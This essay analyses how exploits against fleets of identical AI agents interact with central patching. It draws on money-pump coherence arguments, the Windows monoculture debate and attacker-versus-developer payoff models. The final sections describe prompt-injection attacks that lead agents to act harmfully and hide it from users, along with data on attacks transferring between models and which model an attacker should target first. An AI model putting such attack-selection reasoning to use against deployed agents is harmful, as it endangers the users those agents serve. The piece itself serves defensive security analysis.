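# Central patching of identical AI agents: does exploitation push on the agents or on their developers?

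## Identical agents, exploits and the pressure toward coherence

An AI agent is a software system, usually with a language model at its core, that carries out tasks such as booking travel or ordering supplies with little human supervision. Developers usually build a system once and run it many times, so that thousands or millions of instances share the same model and instructions. Each running instance is a *copy*, and all the copies that one developer has in use are its *fleet*. Every copy has the same flaws, but the developer can often repair the whole fleet with one update. This complicates an old argument in decision theory and AI safety that exploitable agents come under pressure to make their preferences consistent. In a fleet of identical agents, much of that pressure may fall on the developer instead.

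A hypothetical purchasing agent buys fruit for restaurants and runs as a million identical copies. It picks an apple over a pear, a pear over a quince, and a quince over an apple. A trader notices this and sells the copies one swap after another, charging a small fee on each, until every copy holds the fruit it started with and has less money. The trader has found an *exploit*, a repeatable way to make an agent act to its owner's loss and someone else's gain. Overnight the developer issues a *patch* (any change meant to stop an exploit), and by morning none of the copies will complete the cycle of swaps. This is *central patching* because the developer changed every copy and the restaurants did nothing.

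After the overnight change, the agent may rank the three fruits in a consistent order. Or it may rank them exactly as before, while a filter blocks the last swap. The bigger change may instead be at the developer, where someone has set up an alarm for copies that buy the same apple twice. Any of these could end the trader's income, and they may look the same from the outside.

### The money pump

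The standard of consistency in this debate is expected utility. An agent that maximizes it gives every possible outcome a number, the outcome's utility, and takes the action with the highest average, weighting each outcome by how probable the action makes it:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

An agent that maximizes expected utility prefers a supplier who delivers fruit worth 10 nine times in ten and spoiled fruit worth 0 otherwise, an expected utility of 9, to one who always delivers fruit worth 8. *Coherence* means having preferences that maximize expected utility for some choice of utilities and probabilities, whether or not the agent calculates them. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) lists the four classic conditions that together suffice for coherence. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two options, with ties allowed. Transitivity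 requires that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity rules out options so good or so bad that no change in the odds could offset them. Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect into two options doesn't change how the agent ranks them.

The fruit buyer violates transitivity. No utilities fit its choices, since the apple would need a higher number than the pear, the pear a higher number than the quince, and the quince a higher number than the apple. The example comes from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by the researcher Katja Grace. Suppose each swap costs one cent. A copy with an apple pays to swap it for a quince, then the quince for a pear, then the pear for an apple. It ends up with an apple again and three cents less. This is a *money pump*, a series of trades,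 each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less and nothing gained. Running the cycle once on a million copies brings the trader $30,000, and nothing in the preferences prevents the trader from repeating it. Grace also answers the objection that the agent may not care about money. If it prefers any fruit to no fruit, and money buys fruit, then losing money means losing fruit it could have bought.

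A more serious objection, which Grace takes from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, is that any behavior maximizes some utility function. Somebody who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where they began, but the airline hasn't exploited them. Similarly, the fruit buyer might enjoy making the trades. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answers that what matters is the agent's actual preferences, which don't change just because an outsider can describe its behavior as coherent. She imagines an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for the morning classes, and then takes $1 off for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than $5 would have bought. One could invent a preference that would justify these choices. But if the assistant simply wants a good membership and wants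 to save money, and weighs the two differently from one comparison to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards.

### From losing trades to coherent agents

The argument is that exploitable AI agents lose resources and so do worse in competition, which means capable agents should end up coherent, or close to it. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, gave an early version, in which self-improving systems come to express their goals as utility functions and approximate rational economic behavior. Grace separates three ways for this to happen: the agent reforms itself, the process that produces the agent makes it more coherent, or coherent agents outcompete incoherent ones. She calls the result a force but leaves its strength open. She notes that people still choose incoherently in well-known test cases, even after a very long time under whatever pressure exists.

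The AI Impacts page gives four conditions that a force like this would have to meet to change an agent without outside help. We can check these conditions in the case of a single copy of the fruit buyer.

- The agent can detect the flaw. A cycle is a relation among several preferences, and no single choice displays it. A copy that handles one swap and keeps no memory of it has seen only a trade it liked.
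- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for the agent to give the problem priority. Three cents probably isn't.
- The prospect of loss motivates the agent to become coherent. It might instead infer that losing the money was fine, since every exchange along the way was an improvement.
- The agent is in a position to alter its own preferences. A copy of a typical deployed language model is not, because its parameters stay fixed while it runs.

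So self-reform looks like a poor bet for a copy, at least of the kind in use today.

The likely loss also depends on how often real models choose in cycles, which Buchanan and Foster (2026) measure in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They warn that a counterparty could use a money pump to extract wealth from the person a model acts for. They gave twelve models choices between investment portfolios, each with a stated return and risk, and scored how consistent the choices were across sets of three, with 1 meaning no cycles. Four models scored 1, and the lowest, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored 0.857, so a trader would find few cycles to exploit in this setting. The same models did much worse on a different test, where adding a plainly inferior third portfolio shifted the odds between the original two. A seller who can add such decoys has more to exploit, although Buchanan and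 Foster find that the instability shows up in actual choices only when the model is already nearly indifferent.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found preferences that a single ranking blurred by random noise doesn't explain. They had seven models compare pairs of jokes, city populations, atomic half-lives and people in the path of a runaway car. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, a single noisy ranking implies that it picks A over C at least 80% of the time. Shortfalls too large for chance appeared across the models and tasks, even when the wording and the order of the options were held constant. This test is stricter than a search for money pumps, because a model can fail it without its preferences forming a full circle, in which it picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Full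 circles did occur, though. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model holds several orderings, each consistent in itself, and draws on different ones at different times. If so, a trader who deals with a million copies faces the average of those orderings, which can be circular even when each ordering is not. Portfolios with two numbers attached presumably leave less room for different orderings than jokes do, though the city populations, which have right answers, produced shortfalls too.

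Neither study covers the strongest models in use in late 2026, and Buchanan and Foster required models to answer in a single token, with no room for reasoning. That restriction probably matters, because Tak and colleagues found that models across families and sizes meet the four conditions more often when they write out their reasoning before answering. That improvement happened without any trader exploiting the models, so a rise in coherence is not by itself evidence that exploitation caused it.

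Most of the trouble with agents so far has little to do with circular preferences. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents and found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight. The documented incidents are concentrated in agents that operate a web browser and involve prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text on a page and the agent treats it as an instruction. A perfectly coherent agent could fall for this, because the attack targets the agent's understanding of its task. A great deal of exploitation and patching can therefore happen without making anyone's preferences more or less consistent.

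### When the developer does the changing

The four conditions look much easier to meet when they are applied to the developer instead of the agent. A developer with access to records from the whole fleet can see the circle that no single copy sees, and that three cents a lap adds up to $30,000. The developer can also change the model directly. Buchanan and Foster, for example, trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, toward two preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices afterwards closely matched the targets.

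Grace notes on the AI Impacts page that similar conditions might hold for an outside party with power over the agent, such as its creators. But she doubts that coherence is then a separate motive. Creators want an agent whose preferences agree with theirs. If their preferences are more coherent than the agent's, making the agent agree with them will also make it more coherent, so their wish for agreement already explains the change.

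One of her footnotes gives the example of an agent that will pay more for red balls on Tuesdays than on other days. This preference is coherent and doesn't expose the agent to a money pump. But if its owner would refuse a red ball at $13 and the agent buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together have wasted money. The owner then has good reason to change the agent, whether it is confused or just has odd tastes.

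Grace's doubt seems right about the motive but leaves the effect open. A developer who only wants the losses to stop may retrain the model toward a consistent ranking, which also makes the agent coherent. Or the developer may add a simple rule that blocks the pump but leaves the circular preferences in place. The choice depends on cost, time, and who is complaining, factors that the theory of coherence barely covers.

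### Why so many agents are alike

A million copies is an exaggeration for some products, but the agents really are alike. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the high cost of training a leading model and the ease of duplicating it, which let a developer spread the expense over millions of instances. Only well-funded organizations can pay for the training, so there are few such models. Companies that build on these models also have reasons to stay with one. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), making agents different from each other takes resources and gives up the easier maintenance and predictability of a standard.

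Two counts support this. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents they studied rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Of the 20 case-study agents in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 17 ran on proprietary frontier models.

A *monoculture* is a population of systems so alike that one flaw affects most of them. Reid and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical bank that uses five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one base model, which are supposed to check each other. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model misreads. All five agents miss the fraud, and because they agree, the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate.

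Similar agents are not always exact copies, however. Two companies may run the same model with different instructions, filters and tools, and 59% of the deployed agents in the survey part of *Measuring Agents in Production* combine several models. A flaw in the shared model can affect both companies' products, while a flaw in one company's instructions, and the fix for it, affect only that company's product.

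### What to ask about a given fleet

Taking the questions in this order makes it easier to judge what exploitation will change in a particular group of agents, because the early answers narrow the later ones.

1. What does each side gain? The attacker weighs the income from an exploit against the work of finding it, and the developer weighs the cost of a patch against the losses it would prevent.
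2. How far does a fix reach, and how soon? The time from the first use of an exploit until a copy has protection is that copy's *patch delay*. It may never end for an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall the copies.
3. What does selection act on? *Selection pressure* needs differences in survival or spread that depend on a trait, and identical copies do not differ in the trait. The thing that thrives or fails may be a release, a product or a company.
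4. What does the fix change in the agent? It may alter the preferences themselves, or only keep the agent away from one bad trade.
5. How do updates fail? The channel that carries a repair to a million copies overnight will carry a mistake, or an attacker's code, just as quickly.
6. Who bears the loss? If the restaurants pay the trader's fees and the developer's revenue stays the same, the exploit may be well known and still go unrepaired.

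## What the software monoculture debate settled about uniform systems

In the early 2000s, security researchers debated whether a mixture of systems would be safer than having so many computers run Microsoft Windows, and whether patches could provide the same protection more cheaply. Microsoft could write a patch, but its customers had to install it, and much of the argument depends on the delay between the two.

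### The case against Windows

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made the best-known case against the Windows monoculture. Their main worry was cascade failure, in which every computer that an attack takes over goes on to attack others. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can do this very fast if it doesn't have to identify the kind of machine it attacks next. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, so nearly every machine had the same holes and a worm hardly had to tell them apart.

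A second, identical computer protects against a random breakdown, but a worm that can take over the first can take over the second as well. Geer and colleagues wanted different kinds of machine instead. They proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in a government or a critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces, so that customers could leave Windows and still use their documents.

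The paper's publisher was the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had already warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. Dan Geer, the lead author, lost his job over the paper, as Fisher (2004) reports in *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*. His employer, the security firm @Stake, did business with Microsoft, though both companies denied that Microsoft played any part in his departure.

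### Geer's estimate

Two years later Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (2005), worked out how small a risk to each machine would endanger a whole company. Suppose the company has y machines, and each has a probability x of infection over the period of threat. One machine escapes with probability 1 − x, and all of them escape with probability (1 − x)^y, so:

P(at least one infection) = 1 − (1 − x)^y

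This equals one half when x = 1 − 0.5^(1/y). For 5,000 machines, x is about 0.00014, or 1 in 7,200. For 100,000 machines, it is about 1 in 144,000. Any single user could sensibly ignore a risk that small, but the company's overall risk is still 50%.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that infections are independent, which is doubtful for machines that are alike. At the other extreme, an attack might infect all of them or none. The chance of any infection would then be 1 in 7,200 regardless of the number of machines, but an infection would affect all 5,000. Independence is more plausible if we assume that the machines share a flaw and that only chance determines which ones an attacker reaches.

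Geer also assumes that an infection, once inside the company, reaches every machine. The formula gives only the chance of a first infection, so he needs this assumption to conclude that one infected machine means the whole company is lost. Uniformity affects how far an infection spreads, not the chance that the formula gives. If half of the 5,000 machines ran a different operating system with the same individual risk, the chance that something got in would still be 50%, but a worm that could attack only one of the two systems would stop at 2,500 machines.

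### Machines that differ, and the price of diversity

The security specialist Marcus Ranum denied that there was a monoculture. He argued that his Windows machine, like everyone else's, had its own combination of default settings, patch levels, firewall rules, browser settings and antivirus signatures. Geer (2004) quotes this argument in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, his prepared text for a debate at the USENIX technical conference in Boston, and answers that Ranum had confused monoculture with cloning. Geer argues that machines need not be identical, as long as they have enough vulnerability in common to pass a critical threshold, which people may recognize only after they have crossed it.

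Geer's reply preserves the concept but makes it harder to use, since nobody can say in advance how much difference is enough. The record of real worms partly supports Ranum. Schneier reports in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) that the Storm worm reached somewhere between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because some of the others had updated antivirus software or were inside locked-down networks. So small differences of the kind Ranum listed can protect most of a population from an attack that could in principle reach all of it.

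In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a printed exchange between the two, Dave Aucsmith objects on grounds of cost. Companies standardize to save money on buying, running and maintaining their computers, and every additional system needs its own versions of the company's custom applications. Airlines likewise don't fly as many types of aircraft as possible to protect themselves against a design defect that grounds one type. Geer partly answers this objection by arguing that monocultures have their own costs. A single-crop field needs more and more fertilizer and pesticide, and a uniform computer network needs more and more work from its administrators, which rarely appears as a cost of uniformity.

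Continental Airlines considered diversifying its systems after Slammer, a worm that spread in January 2003, disrupted its operations. Its director of information security told eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) that the decision came down to economics, because each computing environment would have needed its own specialized staff. Continental kept its monoculture and spent the money on securing it. Geer never disputed that diversity was expensive, but he thought insecurity would be more expensive. Most of the companies that would have had to pay for diversity disagreed.

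Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist and a former federal prosecutor, debated Geer at USENIX. He argued that replacing one dominant system with two would do very little, because attackers would learn to write worms for both. They might not even need to, since Slammer had disrupted the internet while infecting less than 0.2% of the machines on it. If so small a share could do so much harm, Charney said, operating systems would have to be diversified "not into two but into millions."

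The computer scientist Ed Felten described the debate in *Monoculture Debate* (2004), a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and readers' comments took Charney's point further. One reader imagined a market split equally between Windows, Macintosh and Linux. If a third of all machines is more than enough to choke the network with traffic, an attacker who finds a serious flaw in any of the three systems can do it, so there are three chances of disaster instead of one. Felten accepted this argument for floods of traffic but thought it failed for attacks such as those that wipe hard disks, where fewer victims means less harm.

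Felten's distinction is useful for AI agents. The trader who cheats fruit-buying agents out of three cents a lap earns in proportion to the number of copies that fall for the trick, so dividing the copies between two unrelated models would roughly halve the income from one exploit. The division would hardly affect an attacker who needs only a few thousand hijacked agents, perhaps to flood a website.

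Geer replied in the comments that Charney had in effect granted that monoculture was dangerous and changed the subject to whether there was a good remedy. That seems fair, but the remedy is what a buyer has to decide about. Bradner (2004) called the warnings accurate but irrelevant for this reason. With ten unrelated vendors, an organization could limit the damage from one flaw to about a tenth of its machines, but Bradner doubted that anyone could name more than three. Buyers of AI agents are in much the same position, since almost all prominent agents run on models from three companies.

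### The patching objection

In ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004), the software developer Mike Gunderloy disputed the comparison between software and crops. He argued that developers can fix a database program after a worm attacks it, whereas a farmer whose potatoes get blight has lost them and can only hope to have another crop to eat. He added that security experts are scarce, so a company running eight kinds of web server and five kinds of database will probably secure all thirteen badly. It would do better to choose one of each and learn it properly.

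Both points favor uniformity, because if everything is alike, one repair works everywhere and the experts can concentrate on it. Geer accepted this as a coherent position. In the 2005 article he wrote that there were exactly two ways to deal with a monoculture: embrace it, because identical machines allow consistent risk management, or run from it to survive.

Another calculation in the same article shows how much quick repair could achieve. Geer wanted to know what share of the world's computers belonged to botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines. He took the number of machines captured each day, multiplied it by the average time until someone repaired them, and divided by the number of machines in the world:

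share infected = (30,000 a day × 100 days) / 200,000,000

Geer's answer was 15%, but he seems to have misplaced the decimal point, since these figures give 1.5%. The time until repair matters as much as the rate of capture. If repair took one day instead of 100, all else equal, the share would fall to 0.015%. Splitting the world between two operating systems could hardly achieve a hundredfold reduction.

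Much therefore depends on whether repairs are quick, and Gunderloy's own example casts doubt on that. He describes Microsoft's database team starting round-the-clock work on a patch once Slammer had begun to spread. But Microsoft (2002) had announced the flaw and a patch for it on July 24, 2002, 185 days before Slammer appeared on January 25, 2003. After the outbreak, according to Microsoft (2003), the company re-released the latest patch with an installer that made it easier to apply.

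*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs what happened to the machines that still lacked the patch. The worm fit in a single 404-byte packet, which an infected machine could send to random addresses without waiting for a reply. Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes and at least 75,000 in all. The traffic knocked out cash machines and led to canceled flights. Many network operators began blocking it within an hour, which was fast but far too late to prevent the infections. No one could have written, tested and distributed a patch in ten minutes, but one had already been available for six months.

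Some of the unprotected machines belonged to Microsoft. A company spokesman, quoted in CRN's *Microsoft Failed To Patch Own Software Against Worm*, admitted that some administrators "didn't get around to it when they should have." They probably knew about the patch. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, told the same reporters that patches for this database were difficult and time-consuming to install and could cause the program to fail. Geer and colleagues counted 39 essential Microsoft patches by mid-September 2003, roughly one every six days. They thought two groups had stopped patching altogether: ordinary users who didn't understand their computers and didn't want to, and operators of critical systems who couldn't risk a patch that might break something.

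In the 2004 debate Geer gave this failure a mathematical form. Qualys (2003), a company that scans its customers' networks for known flaws, had analyzed 1.5 million scans and found that the number of machines with a given critical flaw fell by half every 30 days. For less severe flaws the half-life was longer. If a half-life of h days holds, the share still unpatched after t days is:

share unpatched = (1/2)^(t/h)

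A quarter of the machines would still be open to attack after 60 days, by which time 80% of exploits were available, according to Qualys. After 185 days, the time between the Slammer patch and the worm, about 1.4% would still be open, or 14,000 machines in every million. If the half-life were 60 days, 12% would still be open after those 185 days. Geer told the audience that a half-life curve means that for constant effort "you never finish" patching.

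That isn't literally true. With a half-life of 30 days, a million unpatched machines would fall to one in 20 half-lives, or 600 days. The better evidence for Geer's conclusion is that real machines did worse than this curve. Qualys also found that some flaws seemed to persist indefinitely. According to CRN's *Some Vulnerabilities Never Ever Go Away*, the number of machines open to Code Red, a 2001 worm, rose by about 5% between April 2002 and June 2003, presumably because people were setting up new machines with old software. Qualys' *The Laws of Vulnerabilities 2.0* (2009), based on 104 million scans from 2008, again put the half-life at about 30 days, so patching hadn't become much faster. All these figures come from networks that someone had bothered to scan, and patching was probably slower elsewhere.

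Geer also answered the patching objection by pointing out that a vendor can't patch a flaw it doesn't know about. All the worldwide outbreaks up to 2004 had used flaws that were already public, which suggested to Geer that capable attackers were keeping other flaws in reserve. He cited the Witty worm, which appeared less than 48 hours after the disclosure of the flaw it used and started from more than a hundred machines at once. He thought its code was too good for anyone to have written in that time. If he was right, its author had known about the flaw before the public did, and those machines would have been exposed even with every available patch installed.

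### Where the participants ended up

At the 2004 debate, the audience voted on each side's position before and after. Geer had a clear majority both times, though a smaller one at the end. Felten raised his hand for both men. He agreed with Geer that monoculture creates security dangers and with Charney that its critics had no compelling remedy. He saw no contradiction because the two had answered different questions. He expected real competition between software makers to produce diversity, since users have a reason to switch to systems that interest attackers less.

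Schneier took longer to change his mind. In 2006 he told eWeek that the risk had grown since the report. By 2010 he thought the analysis had three flaws, close to the objections he and his co-authors had heard for years. It treated computers as though they were as alike as potatoes, it played down the cost of diversity, and it overlooked how little variety two or three systems provide. South American farmers grow hundreds of kinds of potato, but a company with two operating systems has hardly any more variety than a company with one, and an attacker can now get in through either. Schneier still called monoculture dangerous, but he thought one system locked down by experts was far more secure than two run by people who knew less about them. He quoted Mark Twain's advice to put all your eggs in one basket and guard the basket. In 2006 Geer had used the same image to complain that everyone had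 committed their eggs to a basket called patch management.

The most developed compromise came from the computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (not Schneier). In 2007 the US Air Force was about to put the same software on nearly all its new desktop computers, and it asked for a workshop on the risks. The resulting report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider 2008), classifies attacks by the kind of mistake they exploit. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how a machine is set up. Uniformity protects against these, because experts can work out one good setup and install it everywhere. Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself, and uniformity makes these worse. Trust attacks exploit misplaced trust between machines, so one weakly defended machine can expose its neighbors, in mixed networks as well as uniform ones.

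Birman and Schneider believed that configuration attacks were the most common, although the workshop had no data to confirm it. They also expected attackers to turn to software errors once a standard setup had removed the easier targets. The Air Force should therefore go ahead with its monoculture and add automated diversity, which randomly changes details such as where each copy of a program keeps things in memory, without changing what the program does. An attack built for one copy then usually crashes another instead of taking control of it. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) calls this combination a very sensible defense. Microsoft had already built a version of automated diversity into Windows Vista, and Geer told eWeek that this was a vindication.

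It wouldn't protect the fruit buyer, however. The buyer's circular preferences are part of what the program does, so a change that preserves the program's behavior preserves them too. Varying AI agents enough to stop a money pump would mean making some of them choose differently, which customers who paid for identical agents may not want.

### When the vendor runs the software

When an AI agent runs on its developer's own servers, central patching largely removes the step that failed before Slammer. The half-life curve reflected thousands of administrators deciding separately when to patch, whereas the developer of a hosted fleet makes one decision for every copy. That removes Geer's main practical objection to embracing the monoculture. The objection still applies to open-weight models running on customers' own machines, where the situation is much as it was in 2003.

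Under central control, cautious users who used to test a patch before installing it also get the repair when everyone else does, but they can no longer refuse a bad one. Geer and colleagues warned in 2003 that patches to very complex software regularly create new flaws.

Ranum's objection becomes weaker because part of the variety he described came from people patching their machines at different times, and a central update puts every copy on the same version. Customers may still give their agents different instructions and tools, which could stop some exploits, but a hosted fleet is more uniform than Windows machines ever were. Gunderloy's argument about scarce experts becomes stronger, because the experts now work for the developer and one good repair protects every customer.

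Geer's assumption that an attack spreads freely between machines matters less for AI agents. A worm had to travel from machine to machine, but a trader with a working exploit can approach one copy after another through the same public service. Geer's formula still gives the probability that at least one copy meets such a trader. With a million copies, that probability is 50% when each copy's risk is about 1 in 1.4 million. But one loss no longer means that every copy is lost. After the first loss, the trader knows the exploit is worth repeating, and the developer has a first chance to notice.

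The formula can also describe that chance. Suppose each exploited copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off an alarm. The odds of at least one alarm are then about even by the 693rd victim, when nearly the whole fleet is still untouched. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis (2005) proposed using monocultures this way in *Application Communities*, with many copies of a program sharing the work of watching for faults and warning one another. They estimated that 15,000 copies of the Apache web server could monitor for new faults while reducing each copy's performance by 6%.

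It is again doubtful that the copies' alarms fail independently. If one copy's alarm misses the exploit because of a weakness that all the copies share, the alarm will miss it on every occasion, including the 693rd. A check that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, such as a customer comparing bank statements, may be more useful than another million copies of the same alarm.

Geer's point about unknown flaws still holds almost entirely. If Microsoft had been able to update every database server itself in July 2002, Slammer would have found very little to infect. But if the company had first learned of the flaw from the worm, controlling every server would have helped little in the ten minutes that mattered. An exploit against AI agents may spread more slowly, and how much the attacker gains in the meantime depends on the payoffs to each side. But when a developer first hears of a flaw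 from its victims, central patching can shorten only the delay after the first complaint.

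## Comparing the payoff to an exploit with the payoff to a patch

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, reduce the economics of an attack to one line, for attackers who only want money:

value of an exploit = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

The cost of developing an exploit depends very little on the number of victims. Attackers have to understand a program before they can find a flaw in it, whether it has a thousand users or a million. Popular programs are usually better tested and so harder to attack, but Carlini and colleagues point out that a program with 10,000 users is not 1,000 times cheaper to attack than one with 10 million. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also treats most of the work as a fixed cost.

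A fleet of identical agents therefore multiplies the attacker's income but barely changes the cost of the attack. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) examines this case with a mathematical model of financial agents that share one AI model. It finds that the risk to the whole system rises with the size of the fleet if the attacker's prize grows with the fleet and the cost of the attack doesn't.

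Carlini and colleagues' formula does not include a defender, but a developer who can patch every copy at once also benefits from the size of the fleet.

### Adding the patch

Suppose a fleet has N copies, and an exploit costs the owner of each copy g dollars a day, all of which goes to the attacker. The attacker spends C_e on developing the exploit and can use it for T days, the patch delay. The exploit pays if

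N·g·T > C_e

The developer spends C_p on the patch. Without it, the losses would continue until day H, perhaps the day the developer retires that version, so the patch saves the owners N·g·(H − T). The developer bears only a share s of the owners' losses, for example through refunds or lost customers. The patch pays the developer if

s·N·g·(H − T) > C_p

Treating C_p as fixed is reasonable only for central patching. *Adversarial Knapsack and Secondary Effects of Common Information for Cyber Operations* (Goohs, Savin and colleagues, 2024) gives every patch a fixed cost plus a cost for each machine that needs it. When the developer runs all the copies, the cost per copy is almost zero.

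The numbers in this example are invented. A million copies of the fruit buyer each lose $0.50 a day, which is about 17 laps of the three-cent cycle. The exploit costs $500,000 to develop. The patch costs $2 million and takes three days, and without it the exploit would work for a year. The attacker collects $500,000 a day for three days and nets $1 million. The patch prevents 362 days of losses, or $181 million, so the developer gains from patching if s is above about 1.1%.

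With only 1,000 copies, the attacker would collect $1,500 in three days. Even a full year would bring in $182,500, so the exploit wouldn't pay. The patch wouldn't pay either, because it would save at most $181,000.

The sizes in between are less obvious. The table assumes that the developer bears 10% of the losses and that the attacker can predict whether the developer will patch.

| Copies | Exploit income in 3 days | Exploit income in a year | Developer's saving from a patch | Outcome |
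|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,500 | $182,500 | $18,100 | No exploit |
| 50,000 | $75,000 | $9.1 million | $905,000 | Exploit runs all year |
| 200,000 | $300,000 | $36.5 million | $3.6 million | No exploit, because a patch would follow |
| 1,000,000 | $1.5 million | $182.5 million | $18.1 million | Exploit runs for three days |

The owners of the 50,000 copies are worst off. A $2 million patch would save them about $9 million in total, but the developer doesn't issue it because its own savings would be less than the cost. On these numbers, every fleet between about 2,700 and 110,000 copies is worth exploiting but not worth patching for the developer. If the developer bore all the losses, the range would end at about 11,000 copies.

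There is some evidence that small products go unrepaired. Carlini and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54, and the researchers confirmed 19 real flaws, including three of high severity. They reported the flaws to the developers, but only one developer replied and issued a patch. The researchers suspect the others didn't see these extensions as a priority, which fits a low s. However, some of the contact addresses may have been dead.

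Even a patch that saves the developer more than it costs may have to wait, because developers usually have more flaws than they can fix at once. *CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025), a simulation of attackers and defenders, ranks flaws by expected loss divided by the cost of the patch. For the million-copy fleet, the developer's saving is about nine times the cost. If other flaws have higher ratios, a developer who follows this rule will fix them first, and T will grow.

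### The delay that deters an attack

Setting the attacker's income equal to the cost gives the longest patch delay at which the exploit still doesn't pay:

T = C_e / (N·g)

For the million copies this is one day. For 100,000 copies it is ten days, and for 10 million copies it is 2.4 hours.

Both payoffs grow in proportion to N, but a larger fleet makes the developer more willing to patch and less able to deter attacks. With 10 million copies, a patch that takes three days saves the owners $1.81 billion and still costs $2 million, so the developer has ten times as much reason to issue it. But the developer also has to patch ten times as fast to deter the attack. Spending more speeds up the work only up to a point, because someone still has to notice the losses, find the cause and test a repair.

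A patch can prevent nearly all the harm from an exploit even if it fails to deter attackers. In the illustration, three days of losses are less than 1% of what the owners would lose in a year. But deterrence would also save the developer the $2 million cost of the patch.

A few slow patches can undo the deterrent effect of many fast ones, because attackers have to spend C_e before they know how long an exploit will last and so must judge by the average delay. Suppose a developer patches nine exploits out of ten in one day and the tenth in 30 days. An exploit patched in one day only breaks even, but the average delay is 3.9 days, so the average exploit nets $1.45 million.

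Attackers may also have a head start. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites the security company VulnCheck, which counted 884 software flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited nearly 29% of these flaws on or before the day they were published.

### Splitting the fleet into variants

The developer could instead divide the million copies among ten variants with different flaws. An exploit for one variant reaches 100,000 copies and earns $150,000 in three days, but costs $500,000 to develop. Developing exploits for all ten would cost $5 million and bring in $1.5 million.

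With k variants of equal size, an exploit pays if

(N/k)·g·T > C_e

Only the ratio of T to k matters here, so faster patching and more variants can substitute for each other. Running three variants and patching in three days deters an attacker as well as running one and patching in one day. A developer who patches quickly needs few variants, but one whose safety tests take a month would need more than 30.

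Faster patching can't substitute for variation among the agents when an exploit takes everything at once. Suppose an exploit reaches every copy within an hour and immediately empties a $50 account at each one. The attacker collects $50 million whether the patch takes one day or three, but splitting the agents into ten variants would still cut the income from one exploit to $5 million. Nagaraj and Lee prove a stronger version of this point for irreversible harms. If nothing can intercept the action, no amount of later detection or reversal can replace prevention.

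#### When exploits transfer

The advantage of variety shrinks if an exploit for one variant also works on others. If it works on a share r of the other variants, the attacker's income is

(N/k)·g·T × [1 + (k − 1)·r]

With ten variants, the exploit is profitable again once r exceeds about 26%. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) makes the same point about ordinary software, where assuming that variants have independent flaws overstates how much work diversity creates for attackers.

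Between AI models, r can be much higher than 26%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people used prompt injection to try to make agents built on 13 models do something harmful and not tell the user. The organizers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time. At those rates, an exploit for one of our ten variants would earn about $740,000 to $1.24 million.

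Attacks rarely transferred in the other direction. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though they worked on other weak models 25% to 64% of the time. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry, with attacks on GPT-5 transferring to other models 82.5% of the time on average. An attacker who faces a mixed fleet should therefore start with the strongest variant. About one attempt in 200 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with one in 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model, but the extra victims may be worth the extra attempts.

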